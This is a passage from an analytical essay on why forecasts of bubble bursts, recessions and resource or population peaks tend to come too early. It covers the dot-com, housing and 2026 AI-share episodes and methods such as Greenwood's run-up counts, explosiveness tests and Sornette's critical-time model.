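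The managers in the sample owned only about 0.3% of all American shares, so the study can't show that hedge funds kept the bubble going or ended it. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) covers a wider range of institutions. From 1997 to March 2000, institutions bought more of the new supply of technology shares than individuals did. When prices started to fall, many kinds of institutions sold while individuals increased their buying. That fits a coordinated sale by professionals, but it also fits professionals reacting faster than amateurs to a fall that had some other cause.

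Stanley Druckenmiller's trades show how hard it was to time the end of the dot-com bubble. In early 1999 Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's Quantum Fund, bet that internet shares would collapse. He was too early, and later bought technology shares. He resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said, according to Abreu and Brunnermeier.

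Julian Robertson of Tiger Management refused to buy technology shares. His clients withdrew billions of dollars, and the money under his management shrank from about $23 billion in August 1998 to about $6 billion in March 2000. On 30 March 2000 he announced that he was closing his funds. The Nasdaq had peaked 20 days earlier and had already fallen by about 12%, although Brunnermeier and Nagel write that Tiger did not survive until the bubble burst. Robertson could not have known that this fall would be different from the earlier ones. Avoiding technology shares was also not Tiger's only problem, since it had lost heavily on the Japanese yen and on shares in US Airways. But the withdrawals followed the pattern that Shleifer and Vishny had described three years earlier.

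### The warnings of December 1996

On 3 December 1996, the economists Robert Shiller and John Campbell told the Federal Reserve's board that share prices were too high compared with companies' earnings. Two days later, Greenspan asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed prices too high. Stanford GSB (2005) describes the phrase as part of a key caution about stock market excess.

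The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, more than doubled from 744 on the day of the speech to 1,527 on 24 March 2000, and the Nasdaq nearly quadrupled. Neither Greenspan nor Shiller had named a date, so strictly speaking their warnings have no timing error. An investor who took them to mean that the top was imminent would have been 3.3 years too early.

The evidence that they were right about the level of prices is less clear than people usually assume. The S&P 500 fell to a low of 777 in October 2002, 4% above its level on the day of the speech, and did not close below its speech-day level until early 2009. The Nasdaq, however, fell below its 1996 level in 2002. On this evidence, technology shares may already have been too expensive in 1996, but the market as a whole was perhaps only a little overpriced, and most of the bubble came afterwards.

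An investor who moved from shares to Treasury bills after Greenspan's warning would have been ahead of those who kept their shares by October 2002, because of nearly six years of interest. But the investor would first have watched others double their money, and a fund manager who made the same move would probably have lost many clients in the meantime.

### Baker's housing warning

In August 2002, Baker argued that American house prices had risen so far ahead of inflation and rents that there was probably a bubble. National prices rose by almost another 50 percent before peaking in the middle of 2006. At their low in 2012, they were slightly above their 2002 level in dollars but well below it after inflation. His diagnosis was sound, but anyone who sold as soon as he made it would have sold about four years before the peak.

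Baker also acted early with his own money. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he cut back his shareholdings a couple of years before the technology crash of March 2000 and sold his Washington flat in 2004, about two years before prices there began to fall.

The housing bubble lasted so long partly because lenders kept finding ways to lend to more people. Baker (2026), in *An AI Bubble Death Watch*, reports that 23% of American mortgages in 2005 were interest-only. Another 11% went to borrowers who could not fully document their income, a share that is usually 2% to 3%. Lenders had little reason to turn borrowers down, because they could sell almost any mortgage to an investment bank, which packaged it for other investors. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's terms, looser lending raised κ, because buyers with easy loans could absorb more selling before prices fell. To predict when the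 bubble would end, a forecaster in 2002 would have had to foresee this loosening as well as recognise the bubble.

### Do payment schedules fix the date?

Some forecasters look for a date in debt contracts, which state when borrowers must pay. *The Teaser Period*, by the anonymous author Groundbreaker (2026), applies this approach to artificial intelligence by comparing it with subprime mortgages, which American banks made to borrowers with poor credit. A typical subprime loan had a low "teaser" rate for two years, after which the payments reset 30% to 50% higher. In March 2007 Credit Suisse published a chart showing that about a trillion dollars of mortgages would reset during 2007 and 2008. Groundbreaker calls this a "reset wall" and describes the defaults that followed as a scheduled consequence of the loans.

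AI companies have signed contracts to rent computing power in data centres that mostly do not exist yet. They must start paying when a centre opens, usually two to three years after signing, whether or not they use the computing power. Groundbreaker counts more than $2.3 trillion of such commitments on the books of the four largest American cloud companies, much of it starting in 2027 and 2028. OpenAI alone had committed to pay $1.4 trillion, with yearly revenue of about $40 billion. On this view, the AI boom will end when these payments come due.

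In *The Timing of the AI Bubble Burst and the Subprime Collapse*, Baker (2026) replied in September that banks had already issued hundreds of billions of dollars of teaser loans in 2004 and 2005, so a chart drawn in either year would also have shown an alarming wall of resets due in 2005 or 2006. Borrowers avoided those resets by taking out new teaser loans first, which they could do as long as house prices were rising and lenders expected them to keep rising. The new loans pushed the resets back two years, much as new oil reserves kept pushing back the forecast date of the oil peak. The resets mattered only once prices stopped rising and borrowers could no longer refinance.

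Baker thinks the AI boom could end before or after the payments start. In his words, "There is no fixed schedule for the collapse." If investors still believe in AI's profits when the payments start, they will lend the AI companies the money to make them. If investors stop believing sooner, the boom will end sooner, because the cloud companies would try to renegotiate the contracts rather than spend hundreds of billions of dollars building data centres for customers they expected to go bankrupt.

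The order of events in housing favours Baker. Prices peaked in mid-2006, before the largest resets and well before Credit Suisse published its chart, so the resets of 2007 and 2008 can't have caused the peak. The economists Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found in 2012 that most borrowers who lost their homes had started missing payments before their payments went up. Falling prices cost more people their homes than the resets did, because a borrower in trouble could no longer sell the house for enough to repay the loan.

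But payment schedules do make a collapse more likely in years when large payments are due. Each time borrowers put off a wall of payments with new loans, someone has to supply the money, and the next wall is usually bigger. A company that could otherwise survive a bad year for investor confidence can't if it has $100 billion due that year. The contracts that Groundbreaker describes therefore raise the hazard rate (the chance that the boom ends in a given year if it has lasted until then) for 2027 and 2028, unless the AI companies' revenue grows fast enough to cover the payments. Even if the hazard rate were 40% in each of those years, the boom would have a 36% chance of lasting through both.

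Lenders can also see the payment schedule and react before the payments fall due. *Is CoreWeave’s Very Bad Week the Beginning of the End* (Baker, 2026) reports that the interest rate on the long-term debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had passed 16% by mid-October 2026. Worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026). In early November, shares in the largest cloud companies were 27% below their peak. Krugman (2026) wrote in *After the Bubble Bursts* that nobody could yet be sure this was the turning point. If it was, the market peaked before most of the payments that were expected to cause the downturn had fallen due.

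## What price data can say about the date of a crash

Traders can't see how many others have recognised a bubble, but they can see the price. If bubbles grow in a recognisable way, a forecaster might be able to tell from the price alone when one will end. Eugene Fama doubts this. In his Nobel lecture he defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) quotes his 2016 challenge: "You have to be able to predict that there is some end to it." He added that all the tests tried so far had failed.

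A list of famous crashes does not meet this challenge, because it leaves out the booms that kept going. American health shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, which would have looked like a bubble to many people. They then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years.

### What follows a doubling

Greenwood and colleagues studied every large price rise in 48 American industries, whether or not it ended in a crash, using monthly returns from 1926 to 2014. They flagged an industry when its shares had returned at least 100% in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. The shares also had to be up at least 50% over five years, which excluded industries that were only recovering from a slump. They counted a crash if the shares fell at least 40% from their highest price at any point in the two years after the flag.

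The rule picked out 40 run-ups, of which 21 crashed and 19 did not. Higher thresholds gave fewer run-ups but a higher proportion of crashes:

| Rise over two years, above the market | Crashed within two years: American industries | Crashed within two years: foreign sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Any two-year period | 14% | 24% |
| 50% | 20% | 36% |
| 100% | 53% | 50% |
| 150% | 80% | 67% |

Yet Fama was right about average returns. The 40 industries returned 7% in the year after the flag and about 0% over two years, which was no worse than the market. Over the two years, the industries that crashed lost 42% on average and the others gained 46%, so an investor who sold every flagged industry would have avoided large losses but missed gains about as large. Average returns were clearly lower only after run-ups of 125% or 150%, and the statistical evidence for that is marginal, with 15 American cases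 at the top threshold.

Whether this answers Fama depends on what he means by "predictable". The odds of a crash rose far above normal, more than the shares' past volatility would explain. But Greenwood and colleagues concede that a rational market could produce the same pattern. If nobody knows how much a new industry will earn, investors can reasonably bid up its shares on good news until bad news arrives.

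The method does much worse on dates. In the 21 crashes, prices rose another 30% on average after the flag and took about six months to peak. Precious metal shares in the late 1970s rose another 107%. In nine cases the fall began within three months of the flag, and the shares lost 41% in the first year. In the other twelve, the shares gained 22% in the first year, enough to ruin many short-sellers who had correctly predicted a crash. During the same technology boom, the flag came in the month of the peak in Switzerland and 23 months before the peak in Germany.

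Six months is also an underestimate of how early the flags were, because Greenwood and colleagues stopped watching each industry after two years. A run-up that crashed in the third or fourth year counts as one that never crashed, so the average leaves out the longest delays. They chose the limit so that late crashes wouldn't inflate the crash odds. Without it, someone could flag an industry in 1996 and claim success in 2000.

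A 53% chance of a crash over two years is equivalent to a hazard rate of about 3% a month if the risk is spread evenly, compared with a normal rate of about 0.6%. Knowing about this fivefold increase is useful to someone deciding how many shares to hold, but the shares are still very unlikely to start crashing in any particular month.

The percentages are uncertain. If the 40 run-ups were independent, the true crash rate after a doubling could be anywhere from 36% to 69%. The real range is wider because some of the run-ups belong to the same boom, including four from the 1920s and four from the technology boom of the 1990s. The foreign data add 107 run-ups, 53 of which crashed, but many of the 31 countries shared the same booms.

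Other information helps somewhat in predicting which run-ups will crash. Crashes were more likely if the shares had become more volatile, companies had issued a lot of new shares, the rise had accelerated, or young companies had risen more than old ones. Heavy trading didn't help, because it was common whether or not a crash followed. Greenwood and colleagues tried many such measures on only 40 cases, which raises the risk of false discoveries, but at least five held up after they corrected for this. Volatility and share issuance also helped predict crashes abroad, but none of the measures showed when prices would peak.

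William Goetzmann's 2015 study of national stock markets since 1900 is more reassuring. He found that a crash was only slightly more likely after a boom than at other times, and that markets that had doubled gave back their gains only about 10% of the time. Part of the difference comes from how he counted. A market that doubles, rises by another half and then falls by 40% ends 10% below the level at which it had doubled. It has kept most of the gain from doubling, but Greenwood and colleagues would call the fall a crash. National markets also contain many industries, which rarely all boom together.

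### Tests for explosive growth

Counting run-ups uses only the size of a rise. Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu (2015) developed a test that uses its shape. It starts from a simple equation for the monthly change in y, the logarithm of a price or of its ratio to dividends:

change in y = a + δ × (last month's y) + random error

If δ is zero, the price wanders at random. If δ is negative, the price tends to return to some normal level. If δ is positive, growth is explosive, meaning the higher the price gets, the faster it rises. With a δ of 0.03, the gap between y and its starting level grows by 3% a month and doubles in about two years.

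This test tends to miss bubbles when it is run once on a long price history, because a price that soars and then collapses looks like one that returns to normal. For each month, Phillips, Shi and Yu therefore run the test on many periods of different lengths that all end in that month, and keep the strongest result. They date the start of a bubble to when that result rises above a threshold they get from simulated random prices, and the end to when it drops back below.

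The test is good at detecting bubbles. On the S&P 500 since 1871 it picked out the well-known episodes, although it also responded to some crashes, since a price can fall explosively too. But it can't give an end date in advance, because the signal switches off only once the price has stopped rising. The signal can also switch on very early. An earlier version of the test, which Phillips, Yangru Wu and Yu published in 2011, dated the start of exuberance in the Nasdaq to mid-1995, almost five years before the peak. The index was then at about 1,000 or slightly below. At the bottom of the crash, in October 2002, it was still at 1,114, so someone who had sold on that signal was ahead by then only because of seven years of interest on the proceeds.

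Two of the same economists have now studied the AI boom. In *From Innovation to Speculation*, Basele, Phillips and Shi (2026) find clear signs of bubble exuberance in most of the "Magnificent Seven", the seven largest American technology companies of recent years. The signs are strongest in a few, such as the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia's profits had also been growing explosively, so its price path alone would be weak evidence of a bubble.

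### Sornette's critical time

Didier Sornette, a physicist at ETH Zurich, built a model that does produce a date. He developed it in the late 1990s with Anders Johansen and Olivier Ledoit. They assume that traders in a bubble imitate one another more and more closely, so that a crash becomes more likely as a critical time, tc, approaches. The hazard rate rises as

h(t) = α(tc − t)^(m − 1)

where α sets the level of risk and m is between 0 and 1. Traders will hold the shares only if they rise fast enough to make up for that risk. If a crash would destroy a fraction κ of the price, the price has to grow at the rate κh, so it climbs ever more steeply towards tc. Sornette and his colleagues add oscillations that speed up on the way, and fit this equation to the price p:

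ln p(t) = A + B(tc − t)^m + C(tc − t)^m cos(ω ln(tc − t) − φ)

- tc is the most likely time for the bubble to end.
- A is the logarithm of the price that the curve reaches at tc.
- B is negative and sets the size of the rise. It equals −κα/m.
- m sets how sharply growth accelerates near the end.
- C sets the size of the oscillations.
- ω sets how quickly they speed up.
- φ shifts them earlier or later.

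The oscillations make the model attractive to forecasters. Each is shorter than the one before by the same factor, e^(2π/ω). When ω is 9, that factor is about 2, so the oscillations might peak 16, 8, 4 and 2 months before tc. A forecaster who could clearly identify the first three peaks could calculate tc. The model doesn't guarantee a crash, because the total risk up to tc is limited. A bubble that reaches tc without crashing stops growing.

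tc is hard to estimate for much the same reason that early data can't determine the ceiling of an S-curve. Suppose a price doubles during 18 months of data. One curve has m at 0.5 and tc six months after the data end. Another has m at 0.2 and tc twelve months after. Without oscillations, the two curves differ by at most about half a per cent over the 18 months, and a share index often moves that much in a day. The forecaster has to use the oscillations to choose between the curves, but random price movements easily produce or hide a few oscillations.

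Sornette deserves credit for publishing his forecasts before the event. On 10 July 2009 his group predicted that the Shanghai share index would most likely crash between 17 and 27 July. The index peaked on 4 August, eight days after that window, lost more than a fifth of its value by the end of the month, and did not regain its peak until 2015. This is one of the most accurate forecasts of a market top. Another of his forecasts failed badly. In 2002 he and Wei-Xing Zhou predicted that American shares would rally until early 2003 and then fall severely until the first half of 2004, but shares rose by about 40% from March 2003 to June 2004.

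The group began the Financial Bubble Experiment in November 2009 to keep anyone from remembering only its successes. It wrote its forecasts in a document and published only a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document. It released the document six months later. Readers could be sure that the group hadn't rewritten its forecasts or dropped the bad ones, and nobody could trade on them in the meantime.

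The first round covered gold, cotton, Brazilian shares and an index of corporate bonds. The forecasts of a top in gold and cotton were too early. Gold peaked at about $1,215 an ounce in early December 2009 and fell by 13% in two months, so the forecast looked successful at first, but gold set a new record in May 2010 and reached about $1,900 in September 2011. Cotton rose from about 75 cents a pound at the end of 2009 to more than $2 in March 2011. Brazilian shares did stop rising, and did not pass their 2010 high until 2017. In the second round, the group diagnosed seven bubbles but gave likely end dates for only four.

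Sornette's group counts a change of trend as the end of a bubble, even without a crash. By that standard, gold's winter fall counts as a successful forecast, but the standard is too easy to meet because almost any price changes trend within a few months. Deffeyes's smoothed average of oil output caused a similar problem. Even under a stricter standard, there are too few sealed forecasts to estimate a success rate.

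Independent researchers have mostly been critical of the fits:

- George Chang and James Feigenbaum (2006) tested the model on American share prices before the crash of October 1987. The data contained almost no information about the oscillations, including their frequency, which earlier papers had treated as the main evidence.
- David Brée and Nathan Joseph (2013) fitted it to 11 crashes in Hong Kong between 1970 and 2008. Only seven gave values in the range that Sornette and Johansen had said was typical, although the model could have predicted the fall of 2008.
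- Brée, Damien Challet and Pier Paolo Peirano (2013) showed that the quality of the fit barely depends on tc. They concluded that the published date ranges are probably too narrow.

The last criticism matters most for forecasting, because the model may describe something real about how bubbles grow and still be too imprecise to distinguish a crash six months away from one twelve months away.

Ecologists and climate scientists use another warning sign, critical slowing down. A system close to a tipping point takes longer to recover from small disturbances. For example, a disturbance that shrinks by 50% a day is halved in one day, but one that shrinks by 10% a day takes more than six days to halve. Fluctuations also become larger, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues (2016) looked for both effects in three American and two European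 share indices before the major crashes of the past century. Prices became more variable before the crashes, but recovery did not slow down. That is not very surprising, because traders could easily profit from slow, predictable recoveries, and their trades would quickly eliminate them.

### Warnings about AI shares

Analysts have been comparing AI shares with earlier bubbles since soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In October 2025, the Bank of England warned that "the risk of a sharp market correction has increased" (quoted in Ball, *when the bubble bursts*). The table lists that warning and three earlier ones. The last column shows how long each came before 6 October 2026, when Nvidia's shares reached their highest price so far.

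| Date | Warning | Nasdaq at the time | Change by 4 December 2026 | Months before Nvidia's high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Michael Hartnett of Bank of America sees a "baby bubble" in AI | 12,658 | +91% | 41 |
| March 2024 | Jeremy Grantham of the investment firm GMO expects the AI bubble to deflate | 16,019 | +51% | 31 |
| July 2025 | Torsten Slok of Apollo calls the largest companies more overvalued than in the 1990s | 20,730 | +17% | 15 |
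| October 2025 | Bank of England | 23,043 | +5% | 12 |

None of the four gave a date, and a "baby" bubble would presumably keep growing for a while. But an investor who sold in May 2023 could buy back at the same price only if the Nasdaq fell another 48%. Since the Bank of England's warning, shares have returned roughly as much as cash.

The warnings continued in 2026, while the chip index rose by 87% between the end of 2025 and 6 October. In January GMO (2026) wrote that similarly amazing innovations had gone through bubbles and busts before they matured. On 8 June, after a sudden fall in the Nasdaq, *Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported an analyst's fear that the bubble was about to pop. On 8 September *Is the AI bubble about to go "pop"* (Weldon, 2026) identified the usual sequence of excitement, massive investment and economic disaster, and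 Nvidia's high came four weeks later. Warnings came so often that some were bound to come just before a high.

Owen Lamont, an economist at the asset manager Acadian, changed his mind. In February, according to a headline in Fortune, he thought there was no bubble yet because only three of his four conditions were met. The missing one was a wave of new share sales, which Greenwood and colleagues also found to be a useful warning sign. Large companies then began to sell shares to the public, and by 12 June, about four months before Nvidia's high, Fortune was reporting that he had "sounded the alarm".

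Analyst Julien Garran calls AI the biggest bubble in history but admits that he can't identify the exact top, according to eWeek's *One Analyst Says AI Is the Biggest Bubble in History*. The evidence on past run-ups supports diagnosing a bubble confidently but not dating its top.

Greenwood and colleagues' rule gives different results for chip shares depending on how much weight Nvidia gets. On a rough calculation from the eight largest American chipmakers, weighted by market value as in their study, the industry had doubled relative to the market by spring 2024, mainly because Nvidia's price had risen almost sixfold in two years. Nvidia's value then roughly doubled again before October 2026. The two-year limit ran out in spring 2026 without a crash, so this would count as a run-up without a crash even if chip shares crash later. The PHLX Semiconductor index limits the weight of its largest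 companies, and on that index the run-up passed the threshold only in 2026. If chip shares crash in 2027, the rule will have been wrong with market-value weights and right with the index's weights.

### A press index with 170 years of data

Investors disagree about whether talk of a bubble is itself a warning. Acadian's *The myth that talking about bubbles prevents bubbles* argues that it is a strong one, citing poems, songs and letters about the bubbles of 1720 and newspaper headlines about a "speculative orgy" in June 1929. Evidence Investor cites research on more than 5,000 crashes to argue the opposite, that prices collapse when almost nobody is worried. American searches for "AI bubble" peaked in early November 2025 and had largely faded by mid-January 2026, so on this view the danger should have been greatest in the months that followed, but chip shares rose strongly until October.

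Marco Grotteria of London Business School, with Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of Cambridge, studied the question using a much longer record. They had a language model read about 796,000 articles from The Economist, going back 170 years. The model found substantial discussion of financial markets in about 468,000 of them, according to Wilkins (2026), *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*. It scored each of these for signs of speculation, and the researchers compared the scores with 22 known bubbles in ten countries.

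The press overstates the risk of a crash. *Business journalists and bubbles* (Roush, 2026) quotes a Financial Times summary of the findings, which says that articles implied on average a 20% chance of a major collapse within six months, and that the figure never fell below 12%. Such collapses followed 5.7% of the time, according to CFi.CN's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026), so even the lowest implied chance was about twice the actual rate.

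Journalists' warnings are still informative when they are stronger than usual. The index gave a 94% probability of a bubble before the technology crash of 2000, and 97% for AI in September 2026. Its overall accuracy is more modest. CFi.CN reports that it correctly signalled 74% of bubble periods, while Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026) describes the figure as 74% of comparisons. If Techkoll is right, the figure probably means the index ranked a bubble period above an ordinary one in 74% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The index also reduced the error in forecasts of the Nasdaq's return over the next year, but only by 11%.

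The 97% figure depends heavily on the choice of statistical method. *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that two alternative methods gave about 40%. It also notes that none of these figures is the probability of an imminent crash. Even when a bubble almost certainly exists, it can last for years, as the Nasdaq's did after 1995.

The figure also came too late to count as a forecast. It describes September, before Nvidia's high, but the press reported it only in mid-November. London Business School published Grotteria and Othen (2026), *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, on 25 November. By then the Nasdaq had fallen sharply. The index may prove to have correctly signalled a top just before it came, but no investor could have acted on the signal.

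### Prices in December 2026

The fall began in chip shares, and the wider market hardly moved at first. The PHLX Semiconductor index closed at 13,218 on 6 October and lost 15.7% in the next eight trading days, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). Bomey (2026) reports in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* that by 20 November Nvidia had lost 47.5% since 6 October, the Nasdaq 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6%. Bomey's list of causes includes tighter credit, a scandal at Nvidia, an investigation into its accounts and votes against new data centres. Much of this news came in November, a month after the high.

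Chip shares fell by more than 10% in both October and November, the first two consecutive monthly falls of that size since 2008 (Ehsan (2026), *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). They recovered a little at the start of December, when an analyst quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) thought that sellers were "running out of ammunition". Three days later the chip index dropped 6.4%, a day after climbing back above 10,000 (Ehsan (2026), *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). The news that day was that Nvidia would probably delay its quarterly accounts and that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets. The Nasdaq closed at 24,187 and the S&P 500 at 7,297 (The Straits Times (2026), *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*).

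That leaves the chip index about 29% below its level of 6 October, but still about a third above its end-of-2025 level of 7,083 (EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026)). A 40% fall from the October level would take it to about 7,930, which is 16% below its current level.

AI shares have recovered from a similar fall before. Between December 2024 and April 2025 the Nasdaq fell by 24%, and Nvidia lost 37% from its January high. Both set new records by the end of June 2025.

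## Is the early bias real, or an effect of which forecasts are made and counted?

Most of the dated forecasts of oil peaks, coal peaks, famines and market crashes that have come due were too early. Some were early because of errors in method, such as fitting an S-curve with too low a ceiling or estimating the size of a resource without allowing for reserve growth. A few warnings may also have helped prevent what they warned of. But many early forecasts can accumulate even when nobody has reasoned badly.

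### The record of a forecaster who knows the odds

Suppose a top has a 10% chance of coming each year, however long growth has lasted, and a forecaster says every January that it will come within two years. Each call has a 19% chance of being right (1 − 0.9²). The top comes in the tenth year on average, so the forecaster makes an average of ten calls. The last two are usually right, and an average of 8.1 fail. Every failed call is early, because a call fails only when the top comes more than two years later.

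These calls are overconfident if the forecaster means them as certainties. But a forecaster who said each January that there was a 19% chance of a top within two years would have the odds exactly right. If a newspaper printed those warnings without the percentage, readers would still count the same eight failures.

Naming a single date doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which date the forecaster chooses:

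| Date given | Years ahead | Early | Late | Average timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely year | Less than 1 | 90% | 0% | +9 |
| Median | 6.6 | 50% | 50% | +2.9 |
| Mean | 9.5 | 37% | 63% | 0 |

A forecast set at the median, 6.6 years, is early as often as it is late, but it misses by more when it is early. If growth continues past 6.6 years, the chance of it ending in any given year is the same as at the start, so the top is on average another 9.5 years away. A late forecast can miss by at most 6.6 years, and misses by 3.7 on average. No single date makes early and late misses equal in both number and average size.

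The length of the boom also matters. A forecaster who gives the true median every January will be early 14 times and late 6 times in a boom that lasts 20 years, but late all 5 times in one that lasts 5 years. Long booms produce more forecasts, since nobody forecasts a top that has already passed, and attract more study. Oil and world population are popular subjects for histories of forecasting partly because they have grown for so long, and that long growth makes early forecasts about them more common than for a typical top.

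### Which forecasts people publish and remember

People who don't expect a top soon seldom publish a date. Suppose a top is 30 years away and 100 analysts estimate when it will come. Their errors are symmetrical, with a standard deviation of 10 years, so the group as a whole is unbiased. If only those who expect the top within 20 years publish, about 16 forecasts will appear, all of them early, by an average of 15 years.

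Bentley and his co-authors compared fourteen oil models in 2009. Eight of them gave peak dates that have since passed, and seven of those dates were early. The other six gave a later date or none, and output has not yet contradicted them. Counting all fourteen models therefore lowers the early share from seven in eight to half.

Rode and Fischbeck (2021) say in *Apocalypse now?* that people observe dated forecasts of climate catastrophe "only in their failure". They collected 79 such forecasts going back to 1970, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from Carnegie Mellon University. By the end of 2020, 48 of the dates had passed without the catastrophe. On average, the predicted date was 22 years away in the 11 forecasts made before 2000 and 21 years away in the 68 made later.

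If the annual risk of a catastrophe is constant, it is correct to keep forecasting it two decades away, so doing so need not reflect bad faith or bad reasoning. The 48 failures are also far from 48 separate tests, because all the forecasts were about the same planet. If they had all concerned one event, and the true median wait had been 21 years throughout, there would still have been a 19% chance that it didn't happen between 1970 and 2020. Forecasts with the nearest dates also expire first. At least 37 of the 48 expired forecasts were less than about 20 years old, so these had given shorter horizons than the average for their group.

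Rode and Fischbeck also measured how much attention forecasts got by counting search results. Forecasts that mentioned no uncertainty about the date, about 43% of the collection, were easier to find online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts and other people in fewer than half of theirs, so the forecasts that were easier to find came disproportionately from people who weren't scientists. Certainty may not be what attracted the attention, because Ehrlich and the then Prince Charles, whom the researchers single out for repeated confident forecasts, would have been easy to find anyway. The study also compared forecasts by certainty rather than by how near their dates were, so it can't show whether near dates get more attention than distant ones, though they are probably more newsworthy.

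Economists have found a similar pattern in their own profession. In 1999 David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum studied twenty years of American growth forecasts. Forecasters whose employers had most to gain from publicity, such as independent consultancies, strayed furthest from the average forecast. A consultancy wins clients when it is the only one to get a forecast right, and few people remember its unusual forecasts that turned out wrong.

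People inside large institutions may instead have reason not to warn of a bubble. The British economist John Kay observes that people who called the "new economy" a bubble before 2000, or saw in 2006 that credit was out of control, were unpopular as killjoys at the time. He adds that they were no more popular afterwards, because if they had been right, others had been blind or negligent. This is one economist's impression, and there are exceptions, such as Shiller, who warned about both technology shares and house prices and won a Nobel prize in 2013. But if Kay is broadly right, forecasters in banks and government agencies should tend to miss peaks rather than predict them too early.

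### Recessions

Recession forecasts are the best test of this, because many countries have recessions and professional forecasters publish figures every year, whether or not they expect trouble. This removes most of the bias from which forecasts are made and counted. In *How accurate are private sector forecasts?* (2001), Loungani, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, called the record of failure to predict recessions "virtually unblemished". He later recalled on his blog, The Unassuming Economist (2012), that private forecasters had predicted only two of the 60 recessions of the 1990s a year ahead, and that about 40 were still undetected seven months before they began.

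*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) is a larger study, covering 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It defines a recession as any year in which output fell, which gives 153 recession years and 1,153 others. Its private forecasts are the monthly averages compiled by the firm Consensus Economics, and its official forecasts are the IMF's.

| Forecast made in | Recessions missed, private | Recessions missed, IMF | False alarms, private |
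|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 147 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 136 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 69 | 72 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 35 | 40 | 33 |

In April of the year before a recession year, forecasts averaged growth of about 3%. Output then fell by about 2% in advanced economies and 3% in emerging ones. Private forecasters predicted only five recessions that early, all in 2008 or later. With three months of the year left, they still expected growth in almost a quarter of the years in which output fell.

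Recessions are usually too short to count as tops in the sense used here, since output soon regains its old level, but they "generally arrive before the forecast", according to Loungani's *How Clear is the Crystal Ball?* (2001). The San Francisco Fed's *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* cites a 1999 study of three recessions that earlier American forecasters failed to recognise even as they occurred, although they did expect the economy to slow. Like the peak-oil forecasters, they were right that growth would weaken but wrong about when, though their forecasts were late rather than early.

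These misses should be interpreted as cautiously as the repeated warnings. Output fell in only 12% of the country-years, so a forecaster who predicted growth for every country and year would be right 88% of the time and miss every recession. A forecaster asked for the most likely outcome should almost always say growth. The 153 recessions are also not independent, because 40 of them came in 2009, after the same financial crisis.

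The way forecasters revised their forecasts is stronger evidence of a real bias. If they made full use of the news, nobody could predict their next revision from their last one. An and colleagues found that when private forecasters moved a growth forecast by one point between October and April, they moved it another 0.35 points in the same direction, on average, by the following October. For the IMF, the further change was 0.21 points. The forecasters could have done better by moving further the first time. William Nordhaus, an American economist, described this habit in 1987, writing that "we break the good or bad news to ourselves slowly". In recession years the forecasters revised faster and the pattern largely disappeared, but their initial forecasts were much too high.

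Fear of embarrassment might explain why forecasters are reluctant to predict recessions, since a false alarm may hurt their reputation more than a correct call helps it. It explains less well why they also missed booms. In the December of an unusually strong year, their forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points below actual growth. An and colleagues think this gives some support to the view that forecasters lack information rather than incentives, and that it is also consistent with slow revision, but they don't claim to have settled the matter.

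### Population

China's population peaked earlier than the United Nations projected. In 2019, the UN expected the peak in 2031. Victoria University's *China's shrinking population is bringing forward the peak of the world's population* reports that in 2022 the UN brought the date forward by eight years, to 2023. That was still too late, because China's official figures show that the population was highest at the end of 2021. Cheddar's *China records 1st population fall in decades as births drop* gives 9.56 million births and 10.41 million deaths for 2022. The timing error of the 2019 projection is therefore about −10 years.

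The UN had assumed that Chinese women would keep having about 1.7 children each. The Pew Research Center (2022) gave an estimated rate of 1.18 for 2022. The projected peak of 1.46 billion people was only about 4% above the actual one, but the population was growing so slowly that a modest shortfall in births moved the date of the peak by a decade.

Chinese officials were late too. Fortune reported in July 2022 that the head of population at the National Health Commission expected the decline to begin before 2025, while earlier forecasts were for 2027. The population was already shrinking. It has now fallen for four years in a row, according to Caixin's *2025年末全国人口14.05亿人，总人口减少339万人* (2026). In 2025 there were 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths, according to Global Times' *Nine provincial-level regions in China post birth rates above 7‰ in 2025* (2026). Even if fertility quickly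 returned to the replacement rate of 2.1, consistent growth would not resume for 40 years or more, according to the Victoria University article, so this can safely be called a peak.

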